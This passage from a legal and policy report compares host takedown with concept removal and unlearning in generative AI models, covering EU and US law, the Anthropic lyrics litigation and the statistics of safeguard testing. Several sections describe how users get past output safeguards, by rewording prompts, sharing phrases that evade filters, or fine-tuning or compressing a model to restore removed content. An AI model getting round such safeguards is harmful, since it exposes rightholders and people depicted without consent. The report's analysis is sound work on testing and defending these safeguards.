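The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, so both Disney and the classmate can use it. Under Article 16, every host must accept electronic notices that explain why something is illegal and give its exact location. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act sets no fixed deadline, but the host must decide promptly and objectively, and give the affected user reasons for a removal. All but the smallest platforms must give either side at least six months to appeal, and software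 alone can't decide those appeals.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires more of platforms such as YouTube, which share large amounts of material uploaded by users. A platform is liable for an unlawful upload unless it meets several conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union lists in its summary of *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022). It must have made its best efforts to obtain a licence, to block works in advance if their owners have supplied the necessary information, and to prevent removed material from returning. It must also act quickly on sufficiently substantiated notices. Article 17 therefore includes stay-down as a duty of reasonable care. The platform must meet "high industry standards of professional diligence" but need not succeed every time.

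In practice, large platforms can do this only by scanning uploads automatically. Poland asked the Court to annul Article 17 because such scanning restricts free expression. The Court agreed that it does, but upheld the article because of its safeguards. According to the press release on the judgment, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material would violate users' freedom of expression. Platforms don't have to block material if they would need an independent assessment to establish that it is unlawful, and users must be able to contest mistakes. In the extracts in *CJEU* (2022), from the intellectual property law site IPPT, the Court points out that exceptions to copyright vary between member states, so the same upload may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

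The Court had used a similar test in an earlier case, *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). In 2016, a Facebook user posted a defamatory comment about Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician. She asked Facebook to delete it and sued when it did not. The Austrian courts asked whether they could also order Facebook to remove other posts with the same or an equivalent message. EU law forbids general monitoring duties, but the Court reasoned that searching for a statement a judge has already found illegal is monitoring in a specific case, which EU law allows.

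An order can therefore cover identical posts, whoever uploads them. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019), it can also cover equivalent posts if the message is essentially unchanged and contains the elements the order specifies, and if differences in wording do not require the host to assess the post independently. The host can then rely on automated tools.

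Stanford CIS (2019), a law school research centre, criticised this solution. If an order is valid only when it calls for no independent assessment, courts seemingly cannot require employees to review the filter's decisions, although such review is a good way to find posts blocked by mistake, such as those of a journalist quoting the insult or a politician rebutting it. The *Poland* judgment later gave users more protection in copyright cases, partly because Article 17 provides for complaints.

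The "independent assessment" test gives different results for the report's running examples. Software can recognise a complete song lyric with little judgement. It can often recognise Darth Vader too, but deciding whether a picture of him is a parody requires judgement. A picture of a villain in similar black armour also requires a decision about whether it resembles Vader closely enough to infringe.

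### The TAKE IT DOWN Act's first months

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms that carry user-generated content to remove such images after a valid request. Platforms have 48 hours to remove the image and its duplicates, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. For duplicates, the Act requires reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

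A request still has to help the platform find the image. Playboy's complaints page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, asks for a signature, contact details, a statement that the publication was not consensual, and information such as specific web addresses. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, which reflects the harm that even a short delay can do. Without one, a person who falsely reports a lawful picture can have it removed with less risk of a challenge than under section 512.

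The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform rules on 19 May 2026. Its guidance for companies, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests numbering each request and keeping the victim informed. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million if each counted as a separate violation. In September, the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a dedicated complaints site once the 48-hour deadline has passed.

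Some of the first enforcement concerned AI directly. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to 12 sites that undress people in photographs, alleging that the sites had no procedure for removal requests. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes the first criminal conviction under the Act and a federal warrant to seize two domains that were publishing forged intimate images. These reports don't show how often platforms meet the deadline.

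The letters to the 12 sites also show the limits of a takedown law. A nudification site could add a complaints form, delete stored pictures on request and still generate new fake nudes. To stop it from making them, authorities need a different kind of law, such as the EU ban or Minnesota's suspended statute.

### Why a model provider may have no safe harbour

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright at each stage of building and using generative AI, concludes that section 512 will protect AI providers only in unusual situations. The rule for carriers covers material that passes through unmodified, whereas a model is useful because it changes and combines what it has learned. The rule for temporary copies covers material that a service keeps after one user's request to answer the next, but a model's weights exist before any user makes a request. The rule for links could protect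 a chatbot that searches the web and directs a user to an infringing page, but it does not fit a model that has the material in its own weights.

Among the DMCA's safe harbors, section 512(c) comes closest to covering generative AI, because it covers material stored "at the direction of a user". Model weights don't qualify, because developers choose their own training data. A provider can argue that a generated picture qualifies, because the user's prompt directs the service to make it and keep it in the user's account. American courts have read the provision broadly. Goldman's *DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor Applies to Embedding* describes a ruling that Pinterest kept its protection even though it reformatted users' uploads and displayed them in its own notifications.

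However, Pinterest's users supplied the pictures, whereas a user who types "menacing space villain" gets the mask and cape from the model. Section 512(c) also protects a host only against liability that arises from storage. Even if it covers a picture in a user's gallery, the provider may be liable for having made the picture.

The safe harbour would add little even if it applied. If a court decides that the user makes the picture, *Cox* already protects the provider from most contributory claims. The studios could still bring a vicarious claim, based on control and direct profit, but section 512(c) withdraws its protection in much the same circumstances. If a court decides that the provider makes the picture, the provider would need the safe harbour but could hardly argue that the picture was a user's upload.

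The same problem arises in European law, where the hosting exemption, now in the Digital Services Act, covers "information provided by a recipient of the service". A user who makes a fake nude of a classmate provides only the original photograph, so the exemption fits the upload much better than the edited version.

Some AI businesses do host material in the ordinary sense. A platform where users share LoRA add-ons, like the one in the Hangzhou case, stores files that users have uploaded, so a rightsholder can identify a particular Ultraman file in a notice. A company that stores customers' training pictures is in a similar position. Falling outside the safe harbour does not in itself make a provider liable, because section 512 preserves every other defence, including fair use.

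### Takedown and concept removal compared

| | Takedown by a host | Concept removal by a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed | A stored file or a link to one | The ability of a model or service to produce something |
| Trigger | A notice that locates the file | A complaint, an order or the provider's own decision, often before any picture exists |
| Speed | Hours or days | Hours for a simple filter, longer for a tested weight edit, and often months for retraining |
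| Precision | One file, though the complaint may be wrong | Usually also affects similar characters, people or styles |
| Verification | Anyone can open the link | Requires many prompts, and access to the weights for a fuller test |
| Recurrence | Someone uploads the file again | Someone rewords the prompt, supplies a photograph or retrains the model |
| Appeal | Counter-notice or complaint | Usually none |
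| Effect on lawful uses | Can remove a lawful picture | Can prevent a whole class of lawful pictures |

Notice and takedown relies on rightholders to find and report infringing material. Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, point out that AI services deliver their outputs straight to users, where rightholders can't see them. Suppose a service makes 10,000 pictures of Darth Vader a day and users post 100 of them publicly. Even if Disney finds and reports all 100, it addresses only 1% of the pictures. A filter at the AI service can reach the other 9,900, which is the main advantage of acting there instead of at the host.

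A host can stop a removed picture from reappearing by comparing each upload with a fingerprint of it, which is how stay-down works for copies. An image generator, though, normally starts from new random noise, so the same prompt gives a slightly different picture each time. Rules on "identical copies" therefore don't cover a second fake of the classmate, although it harms her as much as the first.

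People can appeal a decision only if they know it has affected them. When a host removes a picture, the uploader can object, and a judge can look at the picture. When a model no longer produces Darth Vader, the people affected are future users whose parodies never get made. They may see a refusal message, or only an oddly generic villain, and they have no reason to connect either with a complaint from Disney. A provider could offer an appeal against a filter's refusals, but if it had edited the weights instead, it would need to run a second model to make an exception for one user.

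Search engines in Europe use a method between takedown and concept removal. After a successful request under data protection law, Google hides certain links from searches for a person's name but doesn't have to delete the underlying information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* compares this with suppressing a model's outputs. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required measures that prevent users in the EU from reaching the hidden links through such a search, or at least seriously discourage them. A filter on a chatbot could meet a similar standard. The comparison is weaker for images, because an image service has to recognise new pictures rather than hide known links.

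### A complaint about Darth Vader

Suppose a user asks an image service for Darth Vader as a tired office manager and posts the result on an American image-sharing site. Disney sends the site a notice with the link. The site removes the picture that afternoon without deciding whether it is a parody, because prompt removal protects the site from copyright liability. The user sends a counter-notice. Disney then has to decide whether the picture is worth a lawsuit, and if it doesn't sue, the site puts the picture back within 14 business days.

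On a large European platform, Disney could also supply reference images in advance. The platform would have to use its best efforts to block evident matches, but the office manager image should stay up, because deciding whether the joke is lawful requires an independent assessment.

Disney then sends the same link to the company that runs the image service. The company can delete the picture from the user's account, but the same prompt will produce another. To do more, it has to decide what the complaint covers. It could block that exact prompt, all prompts with the character's name, or all pictures that look like him. Disney's notice doesn't settle this because it identifies only a file.

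*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* uses Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* to show how blocking one character can block others. To keep a model from drawing her, a developer might have to steer it away from cartoon characters with blond hair and blue dresses. The model would then also be unable to draw Alice in Wonderland, Cinderella at the ball and the Blue Fairy. Blocking Darth Vader in the same way would also block many other masked figures in black.

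A careful company would probably block direct requests for Darth Vader, check finished pictures for close matches and allow appeals. Disney would have to test the result by trying prompts, and could never be sure that it had tried the right ones, whereas it could confirm the host's removal by opening a link. The company would have a worse problem if it had published the model's weights, because it could change only later versions in response to a complaint.

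### A complaint about the classmate

If the student posts a fake nude of the classmate on a social network, she can request its removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, and the network must remove it within 48 hours. In the EU, she can send a Digital Services Act notice, which works similarly but has no fixed deadline. She has to repeat the request on every other site that carries the picture. A digital fingerprint shared between sites could save her some of this work, but someone needs the picture to make it. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images so it could recognise and remove them, which is a lot to ask of someone in her position.

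A fake that shows her clothed but drunk at a party she never attended is harder to remove in the United States. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover it. Section 512 helps only if she owns the copyright in the photograph the student altered. She normally would if it was a selfie, but not if a friend took it. State likeness law may give her a claim, but the federal statute section 230 generally protects internet services from liability for what other people post. It has an exception for intellectual property, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* notes that courts disagree on whether this includes the right of publicity. Courts also have not settled whether section 230 covers AI outputs. The NO FAKES bill would fill part of this gap with its own complaints procedure. In the EU, she can send an ordinary notice based on her national rights to her image.

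Unlike Disney, she may not know which image service the student used, so she may not know where to complain. If she finds out, and it is a hosted service in the EU, the provider must fix the weakness in its safeguards once she reports the nude. The best fix is to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, which protects her without requiring a record of her face. Here a general restriction is more precise than a filter for one named person, the opposite of the Darth Vader case.

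No such general rule is available for the clothed picture, because people have many good reasons to place someone in a new scene. The provider could keep a record of her face and refuse to edit matching photographs. That would also stop her from editing her own pictures, unless the provider could verify that she was the one asking, and it would affect anyone the software mistook for her. Blocking her name would not stop someone from editing an uploaded photograph, and it would cause problems for people who share her name, as ChatGPT's name blocks did. If the student used an open-weight model at home, she has no provider to notify, and the only one of these remedies left is takedown from the sites where he posted the picture.

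### Notice schemes for hosted models

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* describes "notice and removal" as one regime that American courts might create without new legislation. AI services would generally be lawful, but a provider would have to act once it knew about a specific infringement. Courts could create this regime by treating users as the direct infringers, by making a provider's response to complaints part of the fair use analysis, or by issuing injunctions that cover only reported works. The provider would accept notices, block the reported works, and close the accounts of users who kept infringing. Rightholders might also submit whole catalogues in advance, as they do with Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads to protected works.

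This scheme is attractive because judges, studios and technology companies have more than two decades of experience with section 512 and share an idea of what a responsible service does. A provider would learn which works to guard against, and a small illustrator could get a response without suing. The agreed order in the music publishers' case against Anthropic and the complaints channel in the EU's code of practice already have some of these features, but neither requires a company to block a work because someone reported it.

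*Cox* has since weakened the scheme's legal basis. The study assumed that a provider would become liable, as Napster did, if it ignored a specific notice. Ignoring a notice is no longer enough for liability, so a provider that regards its users as the infringers has little reason to accept the scheme. Fair use and injunctions could still support it, although an injunction requires a successful claim first.

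The harder dispute is how much a single notice should cover. If it covers only the reported prompt or picture, the provider blocks almost nothing lawful, but a user can avoid the block by changing one word. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* rejects this reading as too literal a copy of the rules for web hosts. If a notice covers everything substantially similar to the work, it protects the owner much better, but the provider has to make legal judgements about pictures that don't exist yet. The provider would probably refuse too many requests, since users who are refused lawful pictures can't file a counter-notice.

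The test from *Glawischnig-Piesczek* is a sensible middle course. A notice would cover the reported work and any equivalents that software can recognise without an independent assessment. For a lyric, that means the text and close variations. For Darth Vader, it means requests that name him and pictures that closely match the ones Disney supplied, with an exception or appeal for parody. For the classmate, it means any intimate picture with her face, because once she has refused consent there is normally nothing left to assess. The test would miss many requests that describe Darth Vader without naming him, and Disney would reasonably call that a gap. But filtering those requests is most likely to block lawful pictures, which *Poland* forbids under Article 17.

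It is debatable whether the limits that the *Poland* ruling set on upload filters should apply as strongly to AI filters. A person whose upload is blocked can't share something they have already made, while a person whose prompt fails can still draw the picture or use another tool. The interference is therefore milder, but it isn't trivial for people who rely on such tools to express themselves. The case for applying the same limits is strongest when a court or statute requires the filter, and weaker when a company chooses to filter its own service.

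### Notice schemes for weights and training data

Notice and takedown works badly for published weights, which the developer can no longer filter or recall. One response that *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* sets out is for courts to treat an open-weight model like a video recorder. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that Sony could sell video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. This approach would keep open models available for research and for small companies, but rightholders would be left to pursue individual users. The comparison is also imperfect because a model may have memorised copyrighted works, while a video recorder is sold without any films in it.

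Courts could instead hold that the difficulty of removal is no excuse, because the developer chose to mix protected works into a model and then release it. Developers who had trained on unlicensed works would then keep their models behind hosted services, and open models would use only public-domain or openly licensed material. Such a ruling would give developers a strong reason to avoid memorisation, but it would put the heaviest burden on those least able to control what happens after release. Even a model trained on openly licensed pictures, such as CommonCanvas, can draw Mickey Mouse.

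Notices could also go to the people who compile training datasets. Removing a known work from a dataset is much easier than removing it from a model, because software can find and delete exact copies. Anyone who later trained on the dataset would not be using those copies. The scheme would not affect models already trained or datasets already downloaded. It would also miss fan art and costume photographs of a character, so it would help the owner of a photograph or a book more than the owner of Darth Vader.

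### The "AI harbour" proposal

Lin and Guan propose a new statutory safe harbour for AI, with different duties for each kind of company. Suppliers of training data would have to disclose where it came from. Developers would have to curate their datasets, reduce memorisation and watermark outputs. Companies that run services would have to maintain up-to-date filters, a complaints procedure and a policy on repeat infringers. A new AI Division in the U.S. Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards developed with the industry. Companies that complied would receive immunity.

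The strongest argument for this design is that it gives each duty to a company able to perform it. Under a simple notice scheme, Disney might complain to a small business whose app uses another firm's model, and the business could do little except block words. Under this design, the developer would have duties before release, which matters most for open weights, and investors would know what compliance involved. Lin and Guan also present the design as adaptable to the EU, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong.

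The main weakness is that developers would receive immunity in exchange for effort. Suppose the Division certifies a developer that reduced memorisation by an approved method, and harmless fine-tuning later brings the memorised text back. The rightholder would face a developer with immunity and a customer who didn't know the text was there. Approved standards could also become outdated. In 2024, compression defeated unlearning methods that had passed the usual tests. Audits that include retraining and compression can reduce this problem, but certificates would still have to expire or change as new attacks appeared.

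Companies may also see little benefit in joining the safe harbour. An American developer that expects to win on fair use doesn't need immunity for training, and after *Cox* a service that argues its users are responsible for the outputs needs it less too. The safe harbour would appeal most to providers that courts regard as making the pictures themselves. Congress would therefore have to decide whether to offer immunity for direct infringement. Section 512(c) gives hosts that immunity only for storing material that users chose to upload.

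## How a provider could prove that its safeguard is good enough

A host can prove that it took down a picture by showing that the link no longer works, but an AI provider has no such simple proof. If the provider tells a court or regulator, "We removed Darth Vader, so we took reasonable measures," that conclusion depends on five assumptions, and the provider needs different evidence for each.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | How it can fail |
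|---|---|---|
| The provider chose the right concept | A written definition with examples of what it covers and leaves alone | The edit covers his name but not the mask and cape |
| The test matches the legal wrong | People's judgements on the question a court would decide | A classifier misses a picture that a jury would call a copy |
| The result holds under foreseeable use | Tests with descriptions, uploads and repeated attempts | Every test prompt contains the name |
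| The result lasts after release | New tests after each update, fine-tuning or compression | The tested version is no longer the one in use |
| Lawful uses survive | Tests on parodies, similar characters and ordinary requests | The service refuses every masked figure |

A provider's claim that its safeguard is good enough can fail because of one false assumption. For example, an edit could survive every model update and leave parodies alone, yet not stop a user from generating the character by describing its mask and cape.

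### Defining the concept before testing

The provider should write down what it intends to remove before it runs any tests. Otherwise it can later narrow the definition to fit the results. For Darth Vader, "pictures made in response to his name" is easy to test but too narrow, because the studio objects to pictures that look like him whatever the user typed. "Pictures that an ordinary viewer would take for him" is closer to the complaint, but testing it requires people to judge the pictures. A lyric needs little definition beyond its text and close variations. For the classmate, the most useful definition is the act of undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph, with no mention of her face.

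The right test depends on the purpose of the removal. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) list six ways unlearning might help companies comply with the EU AI Act, from correcting errors to preventing copyright infringement, and argue that developers need to measure success differently for different uses.

Retraining a large model for comparison costs too much, so researchers rely on substitutes. One is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular item was in its training data. If the attack fails after unlearning, that is some evidence that the model no longer reflects a certain photograph, which may matter to a person who asked for its erasure. This test is of little use to Disney, because removing particular pictures may not stop the model from drawing Darth Vader. For copyright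 in outputs, Marino and colleagues would measure how likely the model is to generate works sufficiently similar to the protected ones, though they consider this difficult.

### Benchmark scores and legal similarity

Many benchmarks for text measure shared words. An exact-match test checks whether a passage appears word for word. Another common score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The old captain locked the child in the lighthouse", and a model writes "A grizzled skipper shut the girl inside the beacon tower". The longest shared sequence is "the … the", and ROUGE-L gives about 0.21 out of 1. If the model retold the novel this way, scene by scene, the score could stay low even though any reader would recognise the story.

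A court compares the works by eye or ear and considers whether the later one took protected expression. Bogen and colleagues describe the common American tests for this as subjective. An overlap benchmark can overstate infringement, since a book review that quotes a paragraph scores highly but may be lawful.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, argue that better metrics alone will not close this gap. A low overlap score doesn't prove that two works are legally dissimilar, because a text can copy the selection and arrangement of a work without crossing a numerical threshold. They also argue that developers generally can't prove a negative, such as that no hostile prompt will ever produce an infringing output. That is true of any large generative model, but a provider with a duty of reasonable care doesn't have to prove that failure is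 impossible. If it has a duty of result, a general proof about the model would not help, because the claimant needs only one infringing output.

### An attempt to score what courts look for

In 2026, Scharrenberg and Sun built PSALM, a system of ten automated evaluators meant to match EU copyright law more closely. Six compare texts on writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, sequence of scenes and fictional world. The other four look for parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements that copyright doesn't protect. For each evaluator, the language model GPT-5-nano answers narrower questions, such as whether two characters share distinctive habits, then chooses one of five scores from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical).

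Their experiment with Llama 3.2 and historical Dutch literature used about 500 writing requests, each paired with a matching passage. They trained separate English and Dutch models on all the pairs, then applied an unlearning method to about 130 of them. This method treats the chosen passages as bad answers.

Before this training, the English model scored 0.18 for similarity to the chosen passages in style and voice. Training raised the score to 1.00, and unlearning reduced it to roughly 0.25 to 0.35. Exact copying of those passages fell to zero, so a developer that measured only exact copying would have reported complete success and missed the remaining similarity in style and voice.

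The remaining average similarity is modest, and in English it is not far above the starting point. But the evaluators still rated some outputs as very similar or nearly identical to the removed passages, especially in their characters and fictional worlds. These outputs are a bigger concern for a provider than the average, because a claimant would sue over one of them. Scharrenberg and Sun also report that no unlearned model became statistically equivalent to the original model. The comparison they print beside that claim is weak support, because it is with the model trained on the books and covers only works the models were meant to retain.

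Unlearning also protected only the works on the list. When prompted for works they were meant to retain, the unlearned models still reproduced the passage exactly in about half of cases. Proof that a provider has removed the reported novels therefore doesn't show that its model won't reproduce others.

PSALM cannot yet replace a lawyer's judgement. It gave the expected score about 95% of the time on 50 pairs of texts that the researchers wrote to test it. This shows that the system applies its own criteria consistently, but it does not show that a court would agree with them. Its largest errors were on characters and pastiche, which would matter most in a dispute about Darth Vader. The study compared only short passages, used no hostile prompts and did not cover images. A provider could reasonably use such a system to choose outputs for people to review, but not to certify a model.

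How much the scores help a provider in court depends on the legal test. If any unauthorised reproduction infringes, the few nearly identical outputs establish liability, and unlearning matters only to the remedy. If the court considers whether the remaining similarity is substantial, the provider can point to the fall from 1.00 to about 0.3 and argue that the remaining similarity is generic. If the court considers whether the provider made reasonable efforts, the testing itself counts in the provider's favour. Scharrenberg and Sun present all three readings as possible.

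The study also found that outputs contained fewer recognisable quotations from the removed works after unlearning, a loss that a provider might overlook. Quotation can be lawful if it is proportionate and names the source, so a method that stops a model from copying a novel may also stop it from quoting one line in a review. To show that lawful uses still work, a provider would have to test requests for short quotations and parodies and report how many the model refuses.

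### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a provider runs 3,000 tests and none of them produces Darth Vader. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard passes all n tests, the provider can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. For 3,000 tests, this limit is 0.1%.

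If the service receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand seeks the character, a failure rate of 0.1% on those 1,000 requests would let through about one picture a day. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, or about one picture every ten days, the provider would need 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the provider would need roughly 4,700 tests in total, with no other failure, to bring it back to 0.1%.

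These limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 prompts name Darth Vader and only 100 describe him. Even with no failures among the 100 descriptions, the failure rate for descriptions could still be as high as 3%. If users send 100 descriptions a day, the safeguard could miss up to three of those pictures a day on average. Running 3,000 small variations of one prompt would be even weaker evidence, because they may all succeed or fail together.

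The limit also depends on how many infringing pictures the automated judge misses. If it recognises only half of them, 3,000 tests with no detected infringement support an upper limit of about 0.2% on the rate of infringing pictures, not 0.1%. The provider can estimate the share missed by having people check a sample of the pictures that the judge passed.

A random sample also doesn't capture how users adapt. If someone finds a phrase that gets past the safeguard half the time and posts it online, 100 people who each try it once will get about 50 pictures that should have been blocked. A random test that finds no failures is therefore good evidence about ordinary use, but the provider needs separate tests by people trying to break the safeguard to show that it resists deliberate attack.

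### Counting the attempts that failed

A provider could also run several tests and report only the best one. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 tests has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Across 20 such batches, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 64%. Claimants can introduce the opposite bias by showing a court only the prompts that got past the safeguard.

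In the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the publishers handed over 4,659 records of prompts and Claude's answers from their own investigation. These records would be much stronger evidence of a weak guardrail if they came from 5,000 attempts than if they came from 466,000. In an order of 23 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused to make the publishers disclose the rest. She agreed that prompts written by lawyers reveal the lawyers' thinking, and found Anthropic's request too broad.

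By October, Magistrate Judge van Keulen had changed her position. She reasoned that because the publishers planned to show that the guardrails had failed, Anthropic must be able to show "the number of times its guardrails did not fail", as quoted in the *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). She then ordered the publishers to state how many of 15,000 records came from them or their agents, how many of those contained lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports that in December she ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts from the investigation after the lawsuit began, successful or not.

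A provider that relies on its own tests should expect to disclose the failed ones too. Even if investigators rarely get the model to produce the removed content, that doesn't always excuse the provider, since a determined user can repeat a prompt.

The court also wanted evidence of what ordinary users did. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of Claude's records. It barred the company from later arguing that the sample did not represent the six months of data it came from. The parties then disagreed about how large the sample should be. The standard formula is

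n = Z² × (1 − p) / (p × E²)

Here n is the sample size, Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share of relevant records, and E is the margin of error as a fraction of p. Both sides accepted that only about 6 records in 100,000 would be relevant to lyrics. Anthropic proposed a margin of 25%, which requires about 1 million records, and the publishers proposed 5%, which requires nearly 26 million. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, or 5 million records, half from before the lawsuit and half from after.

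Only about 300 of the five million records would concern lyrics. Even if none of those 300 contained an infringing answer, the failure rate among lyrics requests could still be as high as 1%. A provider that advertises a test on millions of random conversations may therefore have tested the relevant risk only a few hundred times.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof varies with the claim. In an American copyright case, the claimant must prove copying, but the defendant must prove fair use, so a provider that relies on guardrails for that defence has to show that they work. The Austrian order in *Telekabel* left the internet provider to prove that it had taken all reasonable measures, and under the EU ban on nudification, safeguards are expected to be demonstrably effective. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the provider was careless.

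Whatever the formal rule, the provider holds most of the evidence. A studio can try prompts on the public service, but it can't see the logs, the rejected test results or earlier versions of the filter. A court could fairly expect the provider to explain how a plain prompt produced a forbidden picture, but it could expect more from a claimant who needed thousands of computer-generated prompts.

In their 2025 paper, Scharrenberg and Sun suggest that developers keep signed reports of what they unlearned and how well the removal withstood attacks. Regulators could supply templates and audit checklists, and lawmakers could eventually let this evidence support a presumption of compliance or a safe harbour. A presumption is the safer choice, because a claimant could still rebut it with an output that the tests missed. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that nobody has tested their technical proposals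 at scale. No court or regulator has set a pass mark, so for now a provider can use a report to document its care but can't be sure that a court will find that sufficient.

### Independent tests, logs and retesting

A provider that writes its own test prompts may adjust its filter until it blocks them. Its next score then measures how well the filter handles prompts it was adjusted for. An outside tester can avoid this by choosing the prompts before seeing the system, keeping them secret and publishing every result. The tester should also have people judge a share of the outputs, preferably without telling them whether each picture came from the original model or the edited one.

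Independent testing also has to be done carefully. In the dispute over sample size, Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format citations in their statistical expert's declaration, and Claude gave a real article a false title and false authors. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph containing the citation and counted the error against the credibility of the whole declaration. A provider's report on its safeguard is open to a similar attack if nobody can reproduce its figures.

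Logs of real requests can show what tests miss. ChatGPT Is Eating the World argues that evidence of what users actually did may matter more than an investigator's results, since an investigator may use extraordinary methods. But a filter's log flags only what the filter detected. Suppose the filter blocks 990 of the day's 1,000 requests for Darth Vader. The log lists the ten pictures that got through as ordinary deliveries, among about a million others. A reviewer who picked delivered pictures at random would find only about one of the ten for every 100,000 pictures checked, so the provider should also review pictures that scored just below the filter's threshold.

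Logs contain private conversations, and van Keulen recognised that Claude's users have a privacy interest in them. A provider can reduce the intrusion by keeping counts, filter decisions and version numbers for every request, but the full content of only a small sample for a limited time. Logs can also help claimants, as when the music publishers used Anthropic's monitoring to argue that the company knew about infringement. A provider that keeps no records avoids these problems but can't show that its safeguard worked.

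A test result applies only to the version tested. Fine-tuning or compression can bring removed content back, and even a new prompt-rewriting step can change what the model receives. For each release, the provider should therefore record:

- the versions of the model, filters and hidden instructions
- the prompts, settings and number of attempts, including failed tests
- the detector, its threshold and how often people disagreed with it
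- the number of lawful requests that the service refused

The provider should rerun the old prompts to catch removed content that has returned, and add new ones based on complaints and known workarounds. Anthropic has a practical reason to do this, because the agreed order allows the publishers to challenge its guardrails at any point in the case.

### What an open-weight developer can show

A developer that publishes its weights has to gather most of its evidence before release. It should test the model without any filters, because a score measured behind the developer's filter does not show how the downloaded model behaves. A company that builds a service on the model has to add its own filters and test them together with the model.

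The developer should also try to reverse the removal. It can fine-tune the model on harmless pictures, compress it, and train it on a few pictures of the removed character, repeating the original tests after each change. The report should state how much effort recovery took. For example, it might record that Darth Vader stayed below 1% of outputs after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning but returned after training on 50 pictures of him. This result would support a claim that the removal survives ordinary adaptation, but not that the model can no longer learn to draw him. It would also help a regulator decide whether recovery requires a significant technical modification.

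After release, the developer can still collect reports, test popular modified versions that people share publicly, and rerun its tests when researchers publish a new attack.

It should also keep the original file and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a claimant's copy has a different fingerprint, the developer can show that the forbidden picture came from a modified version, although it may still have to explain why it did not foresee the modification.
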